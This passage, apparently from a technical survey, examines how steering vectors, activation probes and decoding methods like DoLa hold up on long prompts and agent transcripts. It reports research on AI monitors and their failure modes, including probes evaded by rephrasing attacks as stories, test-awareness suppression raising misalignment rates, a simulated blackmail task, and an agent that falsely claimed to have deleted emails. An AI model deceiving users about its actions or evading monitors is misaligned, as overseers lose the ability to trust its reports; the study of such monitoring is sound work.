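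The timing of steering can also reduce its measured effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), steering begins only when the first tool result arrives. With the GPT-OSS model, 23 of the 100 test runs never received a tool result, so steering never began, but these runs still count in the success rates. If steering had turned half of the other 77 runs from failures into successes, the overall success rate would have risen by 38.5 points rather than 50.

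Researchers could measure the damage term directly by comparing a steered model with an unsteered one forced to make the same decision. For a tool call, they would insert the opening marker and let the unsteered model continue. If both models finish the task equally often, steering has changed the decision without harming the rest, and any failures come from the difficulty of the task. If the steered model does worse, the vector is interfering with later steps. Gong and colleagues' method of changing a single activation should do well on this comparison because it leaves the rest of the computation alone. Chen and colleagues add their call-rate vector at every position, so it has more chances to interfere.

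For now, the explanation is partly right. Steering vectors from short prompts can reliably shift a decision the model makes at a known token, especially if the prompt has already prepared the model to act. They improve performance on the whole task when that decision was the main obstacle.

### Developers' tests on simulated agent tasks

AI developers also steer their own models in simulated agent tasks, mostly to find out why a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports such tests. According to the summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, steering with vectors for positive emotions, such as peacefulness or relaxation, made the model deliberate less and act more destructively. Vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration or paranoia, had the opposite effects.

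A developer who tried the "relaxed" vector on short replies would probably see calmer prose and have no reason to expect more destructive actions. The vector reportedly affected actions by changing how long the model thought before acting, which a rating of tone doesn't measure. So a vector's name is also a poor guide to what it will do in an agent.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic's researchers also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release to make it less aware of being tested. The steered model less often mentioned being tested, and in some cases it gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% with it.

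Steering may have raised the rate from zero by revealing how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real, which is the more obvious explanation. Strong steering might also raise the rate by disrupting the model's judgement, whatever the vector represents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to steer with unrelated vectors of the same strength in the same task.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) repeated Anthropic's approach on another model, GLM-5, in a simulated task where an agent has the chance to blackmail someone. It steered all layers at once, as in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, and used mathematics and tool-calling tests to check that the model still worked properly. A news summary by gentic.news reports that control vectors changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors designed to suppress test awareness did.

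That result is for a different model, so it doesn't show that the 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same cause. It contrasts with the tool-call experiments, where random vectors changed few decisions in τ²-Bench. Gong and colleagues changed one activation at one layer to influence one token, while the blackmail test involved every layer and a much less constrained choice. When an intervention is that broad, passing a general ability test is not enough to show that a change in an agent's behaviour comes from the concept the vector is supposed to represent.

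## Do probes built on short texts work on long inputs and agent transcripts?

A probe doesn't change the model's behaviour, so it can't break a tool call or make a reply repetitive. It can still fail on long text, because it scores each token separately and a developer needs one verdict on a whole prompt, reply or agent run. A rule for combining the scores may work on 200 tokens and fail on 20,000, even if each token's score is just as accurate.

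### From token scores to one verdict

The score of token j is the linear probe's output before σ turns it into a probability:

sⱼ = w · hⱼ + b

Suppose a probe for cyberattack requests gives a score of +4 to each of the 50 tokens in such a request and −1 to every other token. The table shows the results of four pooling rules when the same request appears in a short text and in a long one.

| Pooling rule | Formula | 200 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
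|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) · Σ sⱼ | +0.25 | −0.99 |
| Attention | Σ aⱼsⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ) | +3.74 | −0.40 |
| Maximum | the largest sⱼ | +4 | +4 |
| Rolling window | the largest mean of any k tokens in a row (here k = 10) | +4 | +4 |

The mean is (50 × 4 − 150)/200 = 0.25 in the short text and (50 × 4 − 19,950)/20,000 = −0.99 in the long one. With a threshold of zero, the probe flags the short text and misses the long one. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a harmless text averages −1 in this example and the averages of real harmless texts differ by far more than 0.01.

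Attention pooling uses a learned vector q to give some tokens more weight. In the table, each token of the request gets about 55 times (e⁴) the weight of any other token. That ratio is enough in the short text, but in the long one the 19,950 other tokens still outweigh the request. The ratio would have to exceed 100 at 20,000 tokens, and about 4,500 at 900,000, to bring the result above zero. Training on short texts puts little pressure on a probe to learn such ratios, because even equal weights are enough at 200 tokens.

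Taking the maximum token score preserves the signal at any length, but longer texts give the probe more chances of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probe flags 0.2% of harmless 200-token texts, 18% of 20,000-token texts and nearly every 900,000-token text. Averaging scores over a rolling window is a compromise. One stray token at +4 and nine at −1 average −0.5, which doesn't trigger the probe, while a request that fills the window with tokens at +4 still scores +4.

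The best rule also depends on where in the text the evidence is. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rolling window to activation probing. Its task was to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Attention and mean pooling did better on this task than the maximum or the rolling window, probably because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

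### Prompts of up to a million tokens

The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues (Google DeepMind, January 2026) is the most direct test of whether probes still work on longer inputs. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations but no long prompts. For the long test, they placed harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of public code. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

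They also designed new pooling rules. MultiMax learns several scoring vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results:

Σ over vectors i of (the largest vᵢ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is token j's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Rolling attention calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens,

(Σ aⱼvⱼ) / (Σ aⱼ)

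where vⱼ is now a single score for token j, and then takes the largest average of any window. An older alternative keeps a moving average of an ordinary linear probe's scores, Eⱼ = ½sⱼ + ½Eⱼ₋₁, and takes its highest value.

The table gives error rates for some of these probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as the classifier. The harmless conversations in the last column are about cybersecurity.

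| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
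| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

Each probe in the table missed between 8% and 14% of short attacks, but the miss rates on long attacks ranged from 0% to 99%. A developer who tested only on short prompts would have had almost no warning of how widely the probes would vary on long ones.

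Consistent with the dilution example, mean and attention pooling lost the signal, while the rules based on a maximum kept it but raised more false alarms. The number of scoring vectors also matters. A probe trained with MultiMax and using 20 vectors flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 8% for a version with fewer vectors.

Replacing the attention probe's pooling rule with rolling attention cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 3%, without any long training data. Keeping the original rule and adding long prompts to the training data cut the share to 1%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at rules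 similar to MultiMax. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts.

Pooling did not solve the problem of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. Rolling attention missed 26% of these attacks, although its training data included such conversations. The moving average missed only 5% but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations, so it was probably responding to the subject of cybersecurity more than to bad intent. Every rate in the last column is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably had only 61 harmless conversations, too few for the smaller differences in that column to mean much.

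The probes also remained easy to evade. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of classifier in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt. The system lets through prompts that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends only the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone. A cascade could also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars on these comparisons are wide. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

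All of these results concern text that someone else wrote and the model received as input. The researchers did not test whether a probe can flag a model's own output before the model finishes writing it.

### Reading a long reply as the model writes it

A probe that monitors a reply has to classify it before it is finished, but training labels usually cover a whole exchange. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

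Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a remedy. During training, the program averages the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. It then weights the error at each position t by

exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the average score at that position, the sum covers all positions, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, as it should when one flag stops the reply.

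Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break through the model's safeguards. When the probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic cut these exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which is much shorter than Google's long prompts.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe therefore picked out about 110 exchanges for each one the system would have refused. That ratio is acceptable when a second classifier checks the exchanges, but it would be intolerable if the probe alone decided what to refuse.

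In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while a model writes, and compared training them on short and long outputs. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each item by searching the web. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one-line trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies. Training on more trivia questions did not close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long replies trailed those trained on short answers by less than 0.05. Dilution over a long reply can't explain the difference, because they scored each name or date separately, by its highest-scoring token. The architecture and training procedure were also the same,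 so the training data is the likely cause. Unlike a trivia answer, which makes one claim, a long reply mixes true and false claims whose tokens influence one another through attention.

Even the best probes, whose training also fine-tuned small parts of the model, found only about 70% of the invented items at a false-positive rate of 10%. At that rate, a reply with 40 correct names and dates would get about four false flags.

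Probes that predict whether a whole answer is right do even worse on unfamiliar long text. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They measured how much average answer quality rises when a system discards the answers the probe rates least likely to be right. On their scale, 0 means the probe ranks answers no better than chance and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The table shows the results for a probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

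| Training data | Short answers | Longer answers and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Part of the collapse comes from how the longer answers were graded. For the table, a program scored them by their agreement with a reference text. When a judge model graded the same answers, the last column became 0.33, 0.14 and 0.08, which is still a steep fall, but not all the way to chance. Correctness is harder to define for long answers, and a probe can learn one grader's criteria for it.

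Stacey and colleagues found that the choice of token affected how well probes worked on unfamiliar data, even when their scores on familiar data were nearly the same. Probes that averaged over the reply scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on unfamiliar data, while probes that used only the last token scored 0.57 and 0.20. More elaborate architectures made little difference to how well the probes transferred.

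That seems to contradict the Gemini study, where the results depended almost entirely on the pooling rule, but the texts here were answers to science, trivia and medical questions, not million-token prompts. Averaging also loses less here because correctness is a property of the whole answer. Attention pooling isn't a safe default either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it performed almost as well as mean pooling on short replies but substantially worse on longer ones. The paper suggests that when positive examples are rare, an attention probe has too little data to learn which tokens matter.

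### Agent transcripts

An agent's transcript is long, and much of it is tool results rather than the model's own words. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and online shopping, and added pressures such as a corrupted file or a notice from someone in authority. Runs averaged 16 turns, with a limit of 60. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the emails in question.

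The researchers ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. One probe was trained to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Each run's score was the highest token score in the agent's text. Because the activations come from GLM, the probe can respond to contradictions in the text but not to anything that shows up only in the original agent's activations.

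On 332 real runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a falsification, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 18.9% of those 37 runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. With so few positive cases, the 56.8% figure has a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 71%.

The two kinds of rate use different units. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but set the false-positive rate per turn, and an honest run has many turns. If turns are independent, the chance that an honest run of T turns gets at least one false flag at a 2% rate is

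1 − 0.98ᵀ

The probe would wrongly flag 28% of honest 16-turn runs and 64% of honest 50-turn runs. To flag only 1% of the 50-turn runs, its false-positive rate per turn would have to be about 0.02%.

Turns in the same run are not really independent, and the AUROC shows how far off that assumption may be. Let m be the share of deceptive runs that the probe misses at some threshold, and f the share of honest runs that it flags. Every missed deceptive run then has a lower score than every flagged honest run, so all of these pairs are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 leaves at most 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order, and therefore

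m · f ≤ 0.021

At the 2% setting, m is 0.432, so f can't exceed 4.9% if the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. The false flags must then be concentrated in a few honest runs. For a monitor, an f of at most 4.9% is much better than the 28% expected if false flags were independent.

The probe may still not be good enough. If one run in a hundred is deceptive, 1,000 runs contain ten deceptive ones. The probe would catch about six of them and could also flag up to 48 honest runs.

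Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the best results so far on agent transcripts. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 families of data, covering many topics and kinds of falsehood, and trained larger probes that combine several layers. These probes reached an AUROC of about 98% on two collections of agent transcripts outside the training data, slightly better than language models that read the transcripts without the agent's private reasoning.

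Their probes largely avoid the pooling problem. At each step, the program adds a question about the agent's conduct and a one-word answer, and the probe uses only the activations from this last exchange. The score is the difference between the probe's results for "Yes" and "No", which cancels much of what is specific to the transcript. The monitored model's attention therefore has to bring the relevant evidence forward from thousands of earlier tokens, which may be one reason the probes did far worse on the smallest models.

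The results were still improving with more training data when the researchers ran out of it. Four probe designs, ranging from an ensemble of linear probes to a small transformer, had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the designs that combine many tokens reached 0.98 and the linear ensemble reached 0.89.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives remain an obstacle to practical use. On the longer transcripts, they needed a more specific question to keep false positives down. They also set the thresholds for their recall figures on the test data, which a developer can't do before deployment.

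### Architecture, training data or threshold

The AUROC helps separate the possible causes of failure because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If it is high but the probe still misses most cases at an acceptable false-alarm rate, as in *AgentDecept*, the probe ranks most runs correctly but gives a few honest ones very high scores. Lowering the threshold would then catch more cases only by raising more false alarms. If the AUROC falls sharply on new data, changing the threshold won't fix the probe.

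Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a collapse of this second kind in lie detection. They trained several types of probe on Mistral Small 3.1 and tested them on four kinds of lie absent from the training data. A plain logistic probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and simpler and more complex designs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. A probe fitted separately to each test set, on activations from a follow-up question, averaged 0.93. So the model's activations did differ between lies and honest answers, but not in the patterns the other probes had learned from the training data.

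On one of the four sets, where models falsely denied knowing something hazardous, the logistic probe scored about 0.14. A probe that is wrong this consistently detects a real difference but labels it backwards. Reversing its sign would raise the score to about 0.86, but a developer would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to do this.

Probes may transfer poorly between datasets even when the task has the same name. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect claims that a source text doesn't support, using data that included summaries. The AUROC was 0.64 to 0.70 on another dataset's summaries, a drop of 0.10 to 0.17, and 0.84 to 0.94 on that dataset's question answering.

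Broader training data is one remedy, and restricting what a probe can learn is another. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had small Llama models answer questions in the role of deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ along which the characters differed most. They then replaced each activation z in their datasets with three numbers,

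(u₁ · z, u₂ · z, u₃ · z)

and trained the probe on those. The datasets had between 84 and 599 training examples each, few enough for a probe with thousands of inputs to pick up accidental features of the wording. With three inputs it has less room to do so.

Across ten datasets on deception and sycophancy, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test sets, especially where the ordinary probes had done badly. Some lost accuracy on the dataset they were trained on, but a developer would want that trade in a monitor for unfamiliar text. However, the experiment used models of only 3 and 8 billion parameters and included no agent transcripts.

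A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used can also improve it. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations, and 32 such examples were enough to improve them. Without those examples, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried.

Training data therefore explains more of the failures than architecture does. The one large exception is when the input is hundreds of times longer than anything in training and the evidence fills only a few dozen tokens. In that case the pooling rule alone can determine the result, and improving it takes far fewer resources than collecting long examples and training on them.

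Even a good probe may need a separate threshold for long inputs. In the Gemini study, the researchers set the threshold using only short prompts. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks flagged no harmless long prompts, so its threshold was clearly too high for that length. A separate threshold for long inputs might have caught some of those attacks. For agents, a developer would have to set the threshold on many complete honest runs. If a probe flagged none of 300 honest runs, slightly more than the 295 in *AgentDecept*, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% per run.

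## Do decoding-time methods improve long answers?

Unlike probes, decoding-time methods change the text, one token at a time. Researchers have developed many such methods to reduce models' false statements, and DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") is among the most influential. In 2023 it produced large gains on one-sentence answers. Later tests on answers of a thousand tokens or more found much smaller gains and some losses.

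### How DoLa picks a token

Applying a model's output step to the activation at any layer, not just the last, gives a next-token distribution for that layer. Chuang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B and found that the distribution had usually settled by the middle layers for function words and words copied from the question, but was still changing in the last few layers for names and dates. They took these late changes as a sign that the model was adding factual knowledge, and designed DoLa to amplify them.

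At each token, the program computes the final layer's distribution q_N and the distributions of several earlier layers. It picks the earlier layer M that differs most from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far two distributions lie from their midpoint. It keeps only the tokens that satisfy

q_N(token) ≥ 0.1 · (the highest q_N of any token)

and gives each of them the score

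log q_N(token) − log q_M(token)

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three tokens is completing "The capital of Washington State is".

| | Seattle | Olympia | spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Earlier layer | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Difference in log-probability | −0.44 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Probability with DoLa | 14% | 86% | removed |

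Ordinary decoding would most likely produce "Seattle", while DoLa favours the correct answer because that answer's probability rose fourfold between the two layers. If another candidate layer had given probabilities of 0.60, 0.385 and 0.015, the program would not have used it because it would have been too similar to the final layer.

"Spoon" has the highest score because its probability rose twentyfold. Without the filter, DoLa would choose it 81% of the time. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that contrastive methods in general need a filter for this reason.

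The filter also prevents DoLa from changing the choice of token once the final layer gives one token more than about 91% probability, because no other token can then reach a tenth of that. Below that level, DoLa ranks the tokens that pass the filter only by how much their probability rose between layers, and ignores which of them the final layer preferred.

### The 2023 results

Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with ordinary decoding in four LLaMA models. Their best-known result, a gain of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, comes from open-ended answers about a sentence long. The table lists it separately from the multiple-choice results. "Top choice" is how often the model ranks the best true answer above every false one, and "probability on true answers" is the share of the total probability across all options that goes to the true ones.

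| Model | Top choice | Probability on true answers | Free-answer score | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6% → 32.2% | 40.6% → 63.8% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| 13B | 28.3% → 28.9% | 43.3% → 64.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| 33B | 31.7% → 30.5% | 49.5% → 62.3% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| 65B | 30.8% → 31.1% | 46.9% → 64.6% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

DoLa clearly improved top-choice accuracy only in the smallest model, but it raised the free-answer score in all four. On the 7B model, that score came close to ITI's 43.5%, and DoLa needs no examples labelled true or false.

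The 33B model had the largest gain in free-answer score even though its truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and DoLa made the model give that reply much less often. Excluding those replies, the share of truthful answers rises from 39% to 53%. The same calculation gives a gain of about 13 points for each of the other models. This calculation assumes that every such reply counted as truthful, and the set of questions each model answered differed with and without DoLa. Still, the gains suggest that DoLa made short answers more accurate as well as more frequent.

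Chuang and colleagues also tested DoLa on some longer outputs. On school mathematics problems with written solutions, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +2.8 points. On 80 chatbot questions, GPT-4 preferred DoLa's replies, especially for the 13B and 33B models. These replies could run to 1,024 tokens, but GPT-4 judged them overall rather than counting true and false claims.

### Other models and a scoring flaw

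*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and found that most didn't benefit. It used only multiple-choice tests, so its results aren't direct evidence about free-form answers.

They also found a flaw in how the original multiple-choice test scored answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are all zero or negative. The original test instead added up DoLa's raw scores without applying the softmax. Those scores were all positive, so every extra token raised the total. This gave longer options an advantage, and the longest option on TruthfulQA is sometimes the correct one.

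To demonstrate the effect, Da Silva and colleagues added a constant c to every logit of an ordinary model, without DoLa. This adds c · n to the score of an answer with n tokens, so at c = 20, an answer three tokens longer than another gets 60 more points from the constant. The constant raised TruthfulQA scores, even though it contains no information about truth and a softmax would have cancelled it.

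Chuang and colleagues disclosed that they had left out the softmax because scores were higher without it, and that DoLa beat the baseline either way. With the correct calculation, DoLa still raised the original LLaMA-7B's probability on true answers from 41% to 52%, rather than to 64%. But only one of the nine other models, Pythia 6.9B, clearly improved. Qwen 2 72B's top-choice accuracy fell from 44% to 39%, even though Da Silva and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each model.

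One explanation for DoLa's failure in these models is that its main assumption doesn't hold. In many of them, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rise sharply at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer's predictions does little to separate the two.

The two multiple-choice measures can move in opposite directions. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), DoLa raised Llama 3.2 3B's top-choice accuracy from 18% to 54% but cut the probability the model assigned to true answers from 74% to 42%.

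### From one sentence to a thousand tokens

*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods at three answer lengths on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. TruthfulQA tested single sentences, a request for five achievements of a computer scientist tested short paragraphs, and LongFact tested detailed descriptions that often exceed 1,000 tokens. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

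For LongFact, one model splits each answer into separate claims and another checks them. Precision P is the share of claims that are true. Recall R is the number of true claims divided by 128, so it rewards answers that contain more true information. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

DoLa made almost no difference at any length. Across the six models, it changed the TruthfulQA score by −1.6 to +1.2 points, the accuracy of the achievements by −1.3 to +0.5, and F1 on LongFact by −0.8 to +0.6. These results may understate what DoLa can do in long text, because Cheng and colleagues contrasted the final layer with upper layers throughout. Chuang and colleagues had found that upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA but lower ones worked best for long passages and written reasoning. A developer who tuned DoLa on short answers could also choose upper layers and then use them for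 long text.

Cheng and colleagues' own method did much better. Integrative decoding first samples several answers r₁, r₂ and so on to the prompt x. It then builds one new input per sample, containing the prompt, that answer and the prompt again, and runs the model on all of them side by side. At each step it picks the token with the highest

Σ log p(token | text so far, [x, rⱼ, x])

summed over the samples j. Adding log-probabilities favours tokens that are plausible given every sample. With two samples, a token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 beats one with 0.9 and 0.05, because 0.25 is more than 0.045. The method works because a model tends to repeat a fact it knows across samples, while its inventions vary.

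| Answer length | Metric | Gain over greedy decoding, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Truthfulness × informativeness | 3.7 to 11.2 points |
| Short paragraph | Accuracy of listed achievements | 1.1 to 15.4 points |
| Document | F1 on LongFact | 1.6 to 8.5 points |

LongFact precision rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points and recall by 1.9 to 11.4, so the improvement held in long answers and didn't come from saying less. The drawback is the extra computation. With four samples, each token took about 11 times as long as with greedy decoding, and the LongFact test used 16 samples.

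### Higher precision from saying less

A method can raise precision without correcting any false claims. If an answer makes 100 claims, 85 of them true, and an editor deletes 48 true claims and 12 false ones, precision rises from 85% to 92.5%.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85 | 15 | 85% | 66% | 75% |
| Shortened | 37 | 3 | 92.5% | 29% | 44% |

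Precision rises by 7.5 points, but the shortened answer adds no facts and omits more than half of the true ones in the original. That may be acceptable for a medical leaflet, but not when someone has asked for a full account.

Some of the methods that Cheng and colleagues compared with theirs also raised precision but lowered recall. One of them, fine-grained self-consistency, has the model extract what several sampled answers have in common and write a new answer from it. On Llama 3, this raised LongFact precision from 90.0% to 92.5% but cut recall from 70.7% to 47.3%. The average answer went from about 90 true claims and 10 false ones to about 60 true and 5 false.

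### Turning the contrast on and off

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* that DoLa interferes with too many tokens. Their method, ActLCD, uses a small trained network to decide at each token whether to apply the contrast. In training, the network loses five points for omitting the contrast when it was needed and one point for applying it unnecessarily.

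They compared both methods with greedy decoding on TruthfulQA and 120 LongFact prompts. The table shows the change in each test's main score, in percentage points.

| Model | DoLa, sentence | DoLa, document | ActLCD, sentence | ActLCD, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.80 | −3.97 | +16.75 | +3.30 |
| GLM-4 9B | −7.64 | +0.71 | +1.27 | −1.45 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +13.91 | −1.30 | +19.81 | +0.17 |
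| Gemma 2 9B | +13.73 | +1.32 | +15.34 | +1.68 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +2.34 | +0.31 | +8.12 | +1.70 |

DoLa's gains mostly disappeared in long answers. On Llama 3.1, DoLa raised LongFact precision from 84.7% to 85.2% but lowered recall from 92.4% to 83.7%. ActLCD still helped in four models, but its gains were at most 3.3 points on documents, compared with 8 to 20 points on sentences.

These short-answer results look quite different from those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that DoLa made almost no difference. Both teams tested Gemma 2 9B, but with greedy decoding it scored 67.1% in Cheng and colleagues' study and 28.1% in the other. It gave informative answers 98.5% of the time in their study and 51.9% in the other. Differences in the prompts or the judge models probably explain these gaps. In the study with the lower scores, DoLa raised the share of informative answers from 51.9% to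 68.1%, so much of its gain came from getting the model to give an informative answer at all.

*Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests another layer-based method, which had a similar effect. The method boosts tokens whose probability rises sharply across the upper layers. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the TruthfulQA free-answer score rose from 39.4% to 61.2%, while top-choice accuracy rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. The share of "I have no comment" replies fell from 20% to 6%. On Qwen 2 7B, the free-answer score rose from 41% to 62%, although truthfulness fell by almost three points.

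This may explain why the gains shrink in long answers. A model asked for a detailed description rarely declines to answer, so a method that mainly makes it more willing to answer has little to improve. The same researchers tested long inputs on FACTOR, in which the model chooses the correct continuation of a long passage. Their method gained at most 1.7 points over greedy decoding, and DoLa's accuracy on the expert questions fell from 64.8% to 47.9%.

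The choice of baseline can also create an apparent gain. *Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025) contrasts the model's prediction with the one it makes when 70% of the prompt is hidden. On TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, this raised accuracy from 35.4% to 43.2% with random sampling. Greedy decoding scored 48.3% without the method and 48.1% with it, so switching from sampling to greedy decoding would have raised accuracy more than adding Delta did. Delta did help greedy decoding on SQuAD 2, where models answer from a supplied passage. When the passage didn't contain the answer, the model correctly gave none 38.2% of the time, up from 23.6%.

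### Why a better token may not make a better page

A short answer often depends on a single name or date, while a long answer has many more tokens that carry no new fact, and DoLa can get these wrong. Suppose the right next word is a name from the question, with a probability of 0.80 in both layers, while a wrong name rises from 0.03 in the earlier layer to 0.15 in the later one. The right name scores log 1 and the wrong one log 5, so DoLa picks the wrong name 83% of the time. Contrasting with lower layers may reduce this problem, which would fit Chuang and colleagues' finding about long passages.

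Repetition is another risk. Chuang and colleagues noticed that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long reasoning, so they lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared. This penalty improved DoLa's accuracy on reasoning problems but reduced the accuracy of ordinary decoding. In a long answer, it also makes the model less likely to reuse names and terms it needs again.

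Decoding-time methods can cause omissions because they change how models choose tokens, including the token that ends the answer. If the chance of stopping after each sentence rises from 2% to 4%, the average answer shrinks from 50 sentences to 25. The remaining sentences may be just as accurate, in which case precision doesn't fall. On Llama 3.1, SLED, another method that contrasts layers, cut LongFact recall by 13.4 points and left precision almost unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that SLED tends to end answers early.

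A rule that picks one token at a time also can't revise tokens it has already picked. In one school mathematics problem, a man has four toys for four dogs, and eight more dogs arrive. DoLa's solution began by counting four toys to buy for the original dogs, which already had them, and this error carried through to the final answer.

ActLCD addresses some of these problems by intervening less, but it isn't obvious when to intervene. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied the contrast only when the model was confident. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, this method was less accurate than greedy decoding in four of five models. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) instead intervenes only at tokens where the model has low confidence. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's contrast and uses attention to choose the layer.

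### Contrasting with a model trained to be wrong

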